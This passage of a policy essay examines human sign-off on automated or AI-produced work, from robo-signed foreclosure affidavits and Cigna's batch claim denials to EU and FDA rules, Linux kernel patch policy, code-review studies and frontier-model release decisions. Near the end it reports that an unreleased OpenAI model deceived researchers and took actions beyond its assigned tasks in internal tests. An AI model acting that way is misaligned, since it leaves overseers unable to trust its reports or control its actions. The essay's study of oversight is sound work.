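Jeffrey Stephan led a team at GMAC Mortgage that prepared these documents. When borrowers' lawyers questioned him under oath in 2009 and 2010, he said he signed about 10,000 documents a month. If he had done nothing else in a normal working month, he would have had about a minute for each. He admitted that he didn't know what an affidavit contained apart from the borrower's name, the figures and his authority to sign, and that he had not signed in front of a notary, although the documents stated that he had.

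Employees of other companies made similar admissions, and journalists began to call the practice robo-signing. In September 2010, GMAC halted evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon suspended foreclosures too. In 2012, the five biggest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states.

Lorraine Brown, who had run the document-processing company DocX, received the best-known prison sentence, five years from a federal judge in 2013. Her employees had forged signatures on more than a million mortgage documents, and several of them signed the name of the same colleague, Linda Green. Unlike Stephan, who had signed his own name to statements he had not checked, Brown had organised a fraud.

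These signers already faced a severe personal penalty on paper for exactly what they were doing, but it seems not to have deterred them. The chance of being punished must have looked close to zero, because most borrowers never contested their cases and judges rarely questioned a sworn document. Stephan's practice came to light because a few lawyers insisted on questioning him in person.

The lenders' main defence was that the affidavits were nearly always right about the debt. That may be true, and it would help explain how the practice lasted, since signers who never read the affidavits would seldom have heard a complaint.

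### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's PXDX system compares each test or procedure with a list of the illnesses Cigna accepts it for. If the patient's illness isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a doctor. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said 50 claims took ten seconds.

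One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent every working hour on them, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have required nearly 80 full-time doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's design, acknowledged that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors, and called it inefficient.

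The savings depended on doctors not reading the claims. Former executives estimated that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A real review would probably have cost more than that, so without the batch signatures it would have been cheaper to keep paying the claims.

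Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had evidently looked at his records, so reading them did not by itself lead to a better decision.

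Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. A former executive who helped conceive the system said Cigna's lawyers had approved it, though colleagues thought it might be in a legal grey zone.

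Muney argued that the system rejected only claims that Cigna had a right to reject, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care. If the list was medically sound, many of the denials may have been correct. But even then, the software was making the decision, and the doctor's name gave patients the false impression that someone had considered their case.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so few patients would find out if their denial was wrong. In a later letter to the company, reported by ProPublica, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a reversal rate of about 80% for a different kind of denial, refusals to approve a procedure in advance. If both figures had applied to the 300,000 claims, appeals would have reversed 12,000 denials and left 285,000 unexamined. Nobody checked the error rate among the rest, though it was probably lower because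 people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

### What separated the cases

| | TSB migration | Foreclosure affidavits | Cigna denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume per signatory | One launch | About 10,000 documents a month | More than 60,000 denials a month for the busiest doctor named |
| Sorting beforehand | Suppliers tested the system and reported that they were ready, or would be | Other staff prepared the documents | Software chose the claims to deny |
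| Chance of detection | Near certain after a failed launch | Low unless a borrower's lawyer questioned the signer | Low; Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal |
| Power to refuse | Strong; Abarca had helped to postpone the launch once | Weak in practice; signing was the job | Unclear; Cigna sent doctors monthly scorecards of their speed |
| Who paid | The bank, and Abarca personally | Five servicers; a DocX executive went to prison | Patients, unless they appealed and won |

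Owen has 2.4 minutes per change, which is more than Stephan or the Cigna doctors spent, but his position is far closer to theirs than to Abarca's. Like an audit partner, Abarca could ask for more information before he signed. A penalty like Abarca's would suit the executive who decides to launch a rebuilt payment system better than the engineer who approves the thousands of changes that go into it.

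A classifier that sends risky changes to a person could give that person more time for each, so sorting by software isn't harmful in itself. But Cigna's doctors received claims that software had already marked for denial, without the patients' records, and Cigna measured how quickly they cleared them. They were therefore unlikely to notice the software's mistakes. A software company would recreate these conditions if it showed Owen a list of 50 changes with a green tick beside each and a single button to approve them all.

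The chance of detection depends on the defect. If an AI-made change takes a bank offline, customers will complain within minutes and investigators will look for whoever approved it. A bug that overcharges some customers by 40p a month is more like a wrong denial, because few people will notice it and fewer will complain. A signatory who responds only to the risk of punishment would check carefully for bugs that could cause outages and neglect those that cause small overcharges, even if the overcharges did more harm in total.

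It also matters whether the employer loses or gains from a careless signature. TSB suffered badly when its launch failed, so Abarca's interests and the bank's were broadly aligned, apart from the pressure to finish. The mortgage companies and Cigna, however, saved money when signers didn't read. A signer there who becomes careful may lose the job to someone faster, which strengthens the case for penalising the company, or the manager who sets the quota, rather than the signer.

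### Failures that never become cases

All these records come from failures, or from practices that outsiders happened to expose. A release that a careful signatory stopped doesn't lead to a final notice, and nominal reviews that do no harm also go unrecorded. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how common careful or nominal reviews are.

Case records can make a useful penalty look useless. Suppose 1,000 releases contain a serious defect. Careful signatories handle 500 of them and stop 400, while careless ones handle the other 500 and stop 50. If one in ten of the defective releases that get through causes a public failure, there will be 55 cases, 45 of them involving a careless signatory.

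Now suppose a new penalty makes some of the careless signatories careful, so that careful ones handle 700 of the defective releases and careless ones 300. The number of cases falls to 41, with careless signatories still responsible for 27 of them. The penalty has prevented a quarter of the disasters, but someone who read only the case files would find mostly negligent signatures and might decide that it had failed.

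The bias can also run the other way. After a disaster, investigators search the files for anything the signatory overlooked, and they can find something in nearly any file. A letter full of caveats looks damning once the system has failed. Other executives have probably relied on equally weak letters before launches that went well, and no regulator has asked to see those letters.

TSB's postponement in 2017 is a rare example of a stopped release about which some details are public. Abarca helped to delay a migration that was not ready, which is what a named signatory is supposed to do. The delay appears in the PRA's notice only because the migration failed the following April.

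## Rules that require a person to answer for AI output

The rules for QPs, bank models and senior managers apply in much the same way whether a person or a machine did the work. Regulators have begun to write rules specifically about the people who check AI. One of the most detailed is a draft annex to the EU's GMP guide that covers AI in medicine factories. EU inspectors wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, and published it in July 2025.

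### Which models a factory could use

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it would allow only models that are static (they stop learning once in use) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input). A camera system trained to spot glass particles in vials could qualify if the factory then froze its settings.

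Factories should not use generative AI, including large language models, for critical work. This rule is stricter than the US bank guidance, which leaves generative AI to each bank's own controls. For less critical work, a factory may use a language model if qualified staff are responsible for making sure its output is suitable.

It isn't always clear which category an AI-made change belongs to. If a language model suggested the settings for Marta's new dryer and engineers then ran trial batches, the model's effect on the tablets would arguably be indirect, but it would be direct if the model adjusted the dryer during production. Annex 16 would apply in both cases.

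### Testing the model or monitoring the person

Sections 3.3 and 10.5 apply when a firm has tested a model less because the model advises a person who makes the decision. Under section 3.3, the firm should include the person's responsibility in its description of the model's intended use and monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under section 10.5, the firm should also keep records of the reviews. If the process is critical or the firm has tested the model lightly, a person may have to check every output.

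Suppose Niamh inspects vials for glass particles. Her factory could test a camera system on 20,000 vials and let it reject bad ones by itself. Or it could test the system on 500 and have Niamh decide about every vial after seeing the system's result. In the second case, the factory has to know how well Niamh performs. It could slip contaminated vials into her work and count how many she catches. If she catches 90% in the morning and 70% by the end of her shift, the factory might need to give her shorter shifts.

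None of the rules for QPs requires anyone to measure how many bad batches a QP would catch. Section 3.3 would show whether Niamh's review was substantive, though it carries no penalty for her.

Checking every output also becomes expensive at high volume. If Niamh needs ten seconds per vial and the line fills 12,000 an hour, the factory would need at least 34 inspectors working at her pace. With fewer, it would have to test the model properly or slow the line.

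A reviewer who reads every output may still miss some errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations. Each rating looked plausible, and the quality team approved it. When the team compared several months of results, they noticed that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high-risk. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. Its ratings depended on words such as "sterile", and deviations described without them were rated low or medium. An expert in packaging might have caught some of these errors one at a time, but the pattern was much easier to see in the combined results.

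Section 4.3 could also produce useful evidence about human review. A model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a factory would need to know how many contaminated vials its inspectors catch now. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), the consultant Brian Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured this.

### No final text yet

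The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many stakeholders objected to a categorical ban on technologies such as language models. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions it put to experts, including how much human oversight a firm would still need if it had guardrails, which are controls meant to prevent or catch bad output. EMA also asked whether some critical decisions would be unsafe even with both guardrails and human oversight.

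EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations as leads for all six topics. They know how factories work, but many of their members want permission to use AI. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

EMA had expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, give early 2027. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, and the PIC/S news page that carries *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) showed no adoption up to 12 November. The ban on generative AI in critical work is therefore still a proposal, and EMA may soften it.

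### The AI agent that never mentioned validation

US regulators have already acted against a manufacturer that relied on AI. In October 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected a small Michigan company that made homeopathic products for shingles and genital herpes. The agency's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (FDA, 2026), is dated 2 April.

Purolea's owner told the inspectors that she had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records. The company's quality unit had not adequately reviewed these documents. Purolea had also sold its products without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes a good product. The owner replied that she hadn't known the law required validation, because the AI agent never told her.

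The FDA treated Purolea's failure to review the AI's documents as a violation in itself. Purolea had already stopped making drugs, but if it resumes production, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used for GMP work. The agency threatened to seize products and seek an injunction but did not impose a fine.

DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) calls this the first time the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI in its GMP duties. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the letter as the fourth to mention AI.

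The case is weak evidence about how AI affects a competent reviewer. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes or reviewing the batch records. Hubmayr, in *What You're Not Told by AI*, attributes the failure to automation bias. But a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) thought that nobody at the company knew enough about GMP to recognise that the AI was wrong. Someone who doesn't know that process validation exists could read every page the AI wrote without noticing that validation was missing.

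A requirement to employ someone with a QP's training would probably have helped more than a larger penalty. The threat of a penalty might have persuaded the owner to hire an expert, but only if she had realised she needed one.

### A quality unit and a responsible officer

US drug rules don't require a Qualified Person (QP). They give a "quality control unit" the power to approve or reject procedures and specifications. The unit can be a department or, in a small firm, one person. Its staff need suitable education, training and experience, but no authority certifies them individually. The unit's representative who approves an AI-written procedure may sign it, but has no professional status like a QP's to lose.

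Individuals can still face prosecution under American law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in a food warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so, not that he had meant to break the law or taken part. The same law covers drugs. A first offence can carry up to a year in prison, though Park was fined only $250.

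At Owen's company, a rule like this would more likely apply to his manager, Judith, than to Owen. In its letter to Purolea's owner, the FDA told her she was responsible for the quality of her drugs but did not accuse her of a crime.

### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies beyond medicines. Its strictest rules for permitted systems cover "high-risk" ones, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Most duties fall on providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them. A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs compares this approach to product safety law.

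Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

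Suppose Lena works for a recruitment firm in Lyon and oversees an AI system that ranks applicants. If she approves every ranking without looking, the EU AI Act does not make her personally liable, though she could face disciplinary action or possibly a claim under national law. Her employer might be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to organise proper oversight. If Lena were self-employed and used the system in her own business, she would be the deployer and could be fined herself.

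The Act does not generally require the firm to record who approved each ranking. It requires a system's logs to identify the people who verified the results only for remote biometric identification. Lena therefore has a responsibility, but she is much less personally accountable than a QP.

The Act also regulates AI systems, not ordinary software that AI has written, so Owen's payment program would not become high-risk just because an agent changed it. AI used to make medicines is not on the high-risk list either, which leaves most of the detail to GMP rules.

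The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The duties should now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Parliament and the Council both backed these dates in the negotiations. Until then, there will be no enforcement record to show whether the oversight rules work.

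The amendment also weakens a separate duty to train staff. Firms previously had to ensure that employees who use AI had enough "AI literacy", a general understanding of the technology. Now they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

Regulators will also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take much more work. A checklist could confirm that Lena had attended a course and could stop the system, but someone would have to show her rankings that placed women too low to find out whether she would notice.

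### Qualifying a reviewer for one system

Drapeau argues that medicine manufacturers already know how to test people and equipment together. In a media fill, workers at a sterile factory fill containers with a nutrient liquid instead of medicine. If microbes grow in it, the run fails. A pass shows that those workers can work safely with that equipment and procedure, but not that they could do so in another factory.

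He would qualify AI reviewers in a similar way, for one system, one version and one use. A reviewer might have to find an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. If the model or the task changed, the firm would reassess the qualification.

Owen's test would have him review the current agent's changes at his normal pace of 2.4 minutes each. At that pace, he would probably fail however well he understood AI, and his employer would learn that it needed to reduce his workload.

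The method could take a lot of time. Six reviewers who each used three systems for two purposes would need 36 qualifications. If every system changed monthly and every change required a two-hour test for each qualification, testing would take 864 hours a year. The firm could retest only after important updates, but it would have to know about them. As Drapeau points out, the supplier of a hosted model may change it without the factory noticing, so contracts would need to cover such changes.

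Short tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The firm could combine the results with those from routine planted errors, as long as the system stayed the same.

Drapeau also argues that a person can share work with a model but must sign for it alone. This correctly describes current law, but it doesn't show that holding the person responsible is fair. He acknowledges that reviewers must catch failures they may not be able to see, because a model's output can sound just as confident when it is wrong. He also advises companies on workforce qualification, so he has a commercial interest in the solution.

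Stassen (2025), in *The European Qualified Person*, is more optimistic about using AI to support the QP. AI could detect anomalies and trends in complex production data, but it cannot currently replace the QP's scientific judgement or legal accountability. This support would have helped at the packaging site, where the pattern appeared only across months of results. But it could also mislead a QP, as wrong AI verdicts misled the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment.

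Stassen wants QPs to develop AI literacy, while Drapeau considers a general understanding of AI risk too vague to test. A firm could address both points by teaching QPs how a tool works and then measuring whether they reject its mistakes.

### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green (2022) makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems. A welfare agency might defend an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official approves every decision. When something goes wrong, the official may get the blame instead of the people who chose the algorithm.

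This objection applies to the exchange in section 3.3 of less testing for more human review. Suppose the thoroughly tested camera system misses 1% of contaminated vials and the lightly tested one misses 5%. If Niamh catches 90% of the vials the lightly tested system misses, only 0.5% get through, which is better than the thoroughly tested system alone. If she trusts the system too much and catches only half, 2.5% get through. She has to catch at least 80% for patients to be no worse off.

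One reply to Green's objection is that the factory can measure Niamh's performance and stop relying on her if she falls below 80%. Section 3.3 provides for this monitoring but sets no minimum. The AI Act requires competent overseers but does not explicitly require a deployer to measure how many errors they catch, so the objection is stronger against the Act.

The other checks available also matter. An official who decides whether someone deserves a benefit may have no independent test of the right answer. A factory can send vials to a laboratory, and a software company can run automatic tests. Alongside such tests, human review may add some protection even if it misses many errors. But a company that relies mainly on the tests has less reason to present the reviewer's signature as proof of safety.

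Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, rather than simply remove people. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency used the algorithm. Drapeau's tests could supply some of the evidence about oversight, so the two proposals are partly compatible. But Green wants the question of whether to use a system at all settled before anyone chooses a reviewer.

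The proposed ban on generative AI in critical medicine production is a decision of that kind. If EMA replaces the ban with guardrails and a human reviewer, it could address Green's criticism by requiring each factory to show beforehand that its reviewers catch the model's mistakes under their normal workload.

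## Sign-off on AI-written software and AI model releases

Medicine factories have inspectors who can ask how well a reviewer performs. Most software has no such inspectors, so open-source projects and employers decide for themselves who must approve an AI-made change. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, has one of the clearest rules. Anyone may use AI to write a patch (a proposed change), but under the kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*, only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line that every patch needs.

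### What a Linux sign-off certifies

By adding the line, a contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that many other open-source projects also use. In the copy kept by one of them, OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, the contributor certifies one of three things:

- They created at least part of the contribution and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
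- They based it on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a licence allowing this.
- Someone else who certified it gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution, including their sign-off, indefinitely.

The sign-off concerns the right to submit code, not whether the code works. In the early 2000s, the company SCO Group claimed that the Linux kernel contained its code without permission. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, the maintainers, who look after parts of the kernel, responded by asking contributors to vouch for their right to submit code. They also wanted a record of who had submitted what.

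Suppose Agnes asks an agent to speed up a network driver and submits the result unread. The patch has a bug that crashes the computer when two programs use the network at once. If Agnes has the right to submit the code, her certificate is still true. (It is less clear whether she can say she created "part" of a patch that an agent wrote entirely.)

But she has broken a separate rule. The kernel's AI policy makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for "taking full responsibility for the contribution". The documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, a maintainer may reject the patches without a detailed review.

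This gives maintainers an easy way to check whether someone has read a patch. Petr, who maintains the driver, can ask Agnes why she removed a particular lock and refuse the patch if her answer makes no sense, without waiting for a computer to crash. But Agnes could give his question to the agent and send back its answer. A refusal also hurts her much less than a suspension hurts a QP, unless she cares about her standing with the other developers.

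Petr's time is scarce too. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer left the role because poor AI-written patches wasted so much time.

### The tag that maintainers dropped

The policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable, and the developer Sasha Levin promised to write the policy but did not commit to enforcing it. The version that shipped with Linux 7.0 also included an instruction for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI model they had used.

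In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag. In a message quoted by Pinchart (2026), he wrote that not everyone followed the rule and that it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Corbet (2026) mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that he found the tags useful. In another message in the discussion, he wrote that it was "on them" if submitters lied when he asked about AI.

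Layton's side won, and Posch (2026) reported the change in October in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but they suggested putting this in the patch's cover letter instead of the permanent changelog. LPAR (2026) complains in the blog post *Corporate Linux* that when someone finds a terrible defect, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI wrote it.

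That is a loss for anyone who wants to know whether people review AI-written patches less well than others, but it matters less for accountability, because the signatory is responsible either way. Applying the same duty to every patch also avoids giving contributors the reason to hide their use of AI that an extra duty for AI-made changes would create.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had introduced a rule requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder. Amazon's shopping website had been failing. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out.

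A briefing note for an Amazon meeting about outages mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and the later one no longer mentioned AI.

Amazon disputed the story. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

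The two accounts of the approval rule can't both be right. But Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's infrastructure, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, according to internal documents that CNBC obtained. That could mean more approvals, or slower launches and extra tests.

If Amazon's explanation of the incident is correct, a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied, since a person made the change. A senior engineer might have recognised the advice as out of date, but only if told where it came from.

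Senior approval would also take a lot of time. Suppose one senior engineer supervises eight others, who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day. Spending 12 minutes on each of the 40 changes would take a full eight-hour day, leaving no time for other work. Unless the employer reduced the number of changes, the senior engineer's reviews would soon become nominal.

### How people review code from AI agents

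In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects, where no such rule applies. About 61% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%.

Those figures make human review look rarer than it is in projects where people and agents both submit code. In such projects, the researchers found the following:

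| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by an AI agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |
| People and AI | 24% | 14% |

A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and about 30% of those by people. The main difference was that 26% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. Most of the rest counted as human review, but this category included remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so the figures overstate how much scrutiny the code received.

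Researchers disagree about whether review is getting better or worse. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for changes written by people. But the developer who had run the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' changes, while the comparable figure for people's changes was 21.5%. The agents' changes therefore receive more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

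Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, and also grouped all the reviews by how experienced the reviewer was at the time:

- The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.
- The share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.
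- Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the least experienced tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the most experienced tenth.
- The median wait between the opening of a pull request and the review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found the effect of experience remained after controlling for the date and size of the change. It uses the same collection of pull requests, so it isn't an independent replication.

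Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably getting used to approving. The agents may also have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more and check less, as in the review-effort model. The researchers did not measure code quality directly. They treat the drop in comments as a sign of less effort, but reviewers also have less to say about changes they approve, so the extra approvals may explain part of the drop.

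The median reviewer had handled only 17 agent-written pull requests in about seven months, so agents' code was not overwhelming these reviewers, though they presumably reviewed other code as well. If habit explains the result, it can develop at a tiny fraction of the volume of agent-written code at companies like Anthropic.

The wait before a review doesn't measure reading time either. GitHub records when a reviewer submits a verdict, but not how long they looked at the code. A reviewer could leave a change waiting for 13 hours and then read it for 30 seconds.

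Other measures conflict. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests than of people's, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments, on average, for four of the five agents it studied. Automatic comments may explain some of the disagreement, since a bot can leave many comments on a change that no person opens. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, so the code may take more work to review when people do engage with it.

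Reviewers also seem willing to reject AI-written code. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), more review activity was associated with a higher chance of merging for pull requests written by people, but a lower chance for those written by AI agents. Close review may have exposed faults in the agents' code, or poor code may have attracted more comments.

The biggest gap in this research is what happened after the code went into use. To fill it, a study would have to trace later bugs back to particular changes, and compare changes that someone reviewed closely with similar changes that nobody did. The Claude Code team's falling revert rate is relevant, but the team was also changing its tools at the time, so the drop can't show what human review added.

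### Who approves a new AI model

Approving a model is very different from approving a pull request. Companies release far fewer models than code changes and test each model before release, so the approver has time to read the results.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and how they decide whether their safeguards are good enough. They revise these documents often, so the details may since have changed. In the versions from 2025, the main arrangements were:

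| Company | Who decides | Who advises or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff report on the model's abilities and safeguards; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, learn of the decision |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation; the board can reverse the decision |
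| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body, such as an internal safety council | Staff prepare a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable |

Anthropic comes closest to having a Qualified Person. In 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, its Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, Sam Altman or his delegate decides whether to release a model. Under Google DeepMind's framework a group decides, so an outsider can't tell which person would have to answer for a bad release.

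None of the three frameworks sets a personal penalty for approving a dangerous model. An executive might lose their job, and general company law or criminal law might apply in an extreme case, but there is no equivalent of suspending a QP or fining a British senior manager. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the company pays them.

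The people who decide on a launch also tend to benefit from it. A founder or chief executive usually has a large financial stake in the company, and a delay can help its competitors. A QP also depends on a firm that wants to sell its product, but belongs to a profession outside the firm.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

An AI company can stop a release without a personal penalty. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

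*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

The review was clearly substantive, but OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to be careful. Customers might abandon an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had other models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month. A company with one nearly finished model, falling revenue and ambiguous test results would face a harder decision.

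An outsider can't judge how reliable the process is from one stopped release. They would also need to know whether OpenAI released other models despite similar warnings, and what problems its tests missed.

### Auditing the firm or naming an officer

Governments have so far mostly placed duties on companies. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments implement the voluntary White House accord that companies signed in September.

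An auditor can compare a company's claims with its records and may notice problems that executives have stopped seeing. But the company pays the auditor and still decides whether to release the model. If a release goes wrong, each might blame the other.

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required companies developing the largest AI models to send the state attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An earlier version made the officer certify the statement under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that before the final vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out large, expensive models regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. The state's 2025 law did not bring back the signed statement.

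A future law could instead require an officer to certify each release. There is a reasonable case for this, since there would be few certificates and the officer would have the power to delay the launch and pay for more tests. The officer would be in a similar position to TSB's chief information officer, who had to decide whether he could rely on other people's assurances about one large launch.

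The wording of the certificate would affect how hard the officer looked for problems. A certificate that said "To my knowledge, this model is safe" would, like the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, give the officer little reason to look. A more useful certificate would list the tests the company had completed, the results that worried staff, and what the officer did about each one. An investigator could check those statements even if experts disagreed about whether the model was safe.

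Opponents could reply that nobody can yet certify the safety of a powerful model the way a laboratory confirms the dose in a tablet. Tests cover only some situations, and a model may behave differently once millions of people use it. They could argue that it would be fairer to penalise officers only for making false statements or ignoring warnings.

### Planting defects

Whoever signs, an employer or regulator needs a way to tell whether the review is substantive. Airport security has long used planted fake threats for this. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags it, the system displays a message that it was a test. Supervisors learn how many of the fake threats each screener catches, and screeners see threats more often, which helps counter the tendency to miss rare things.

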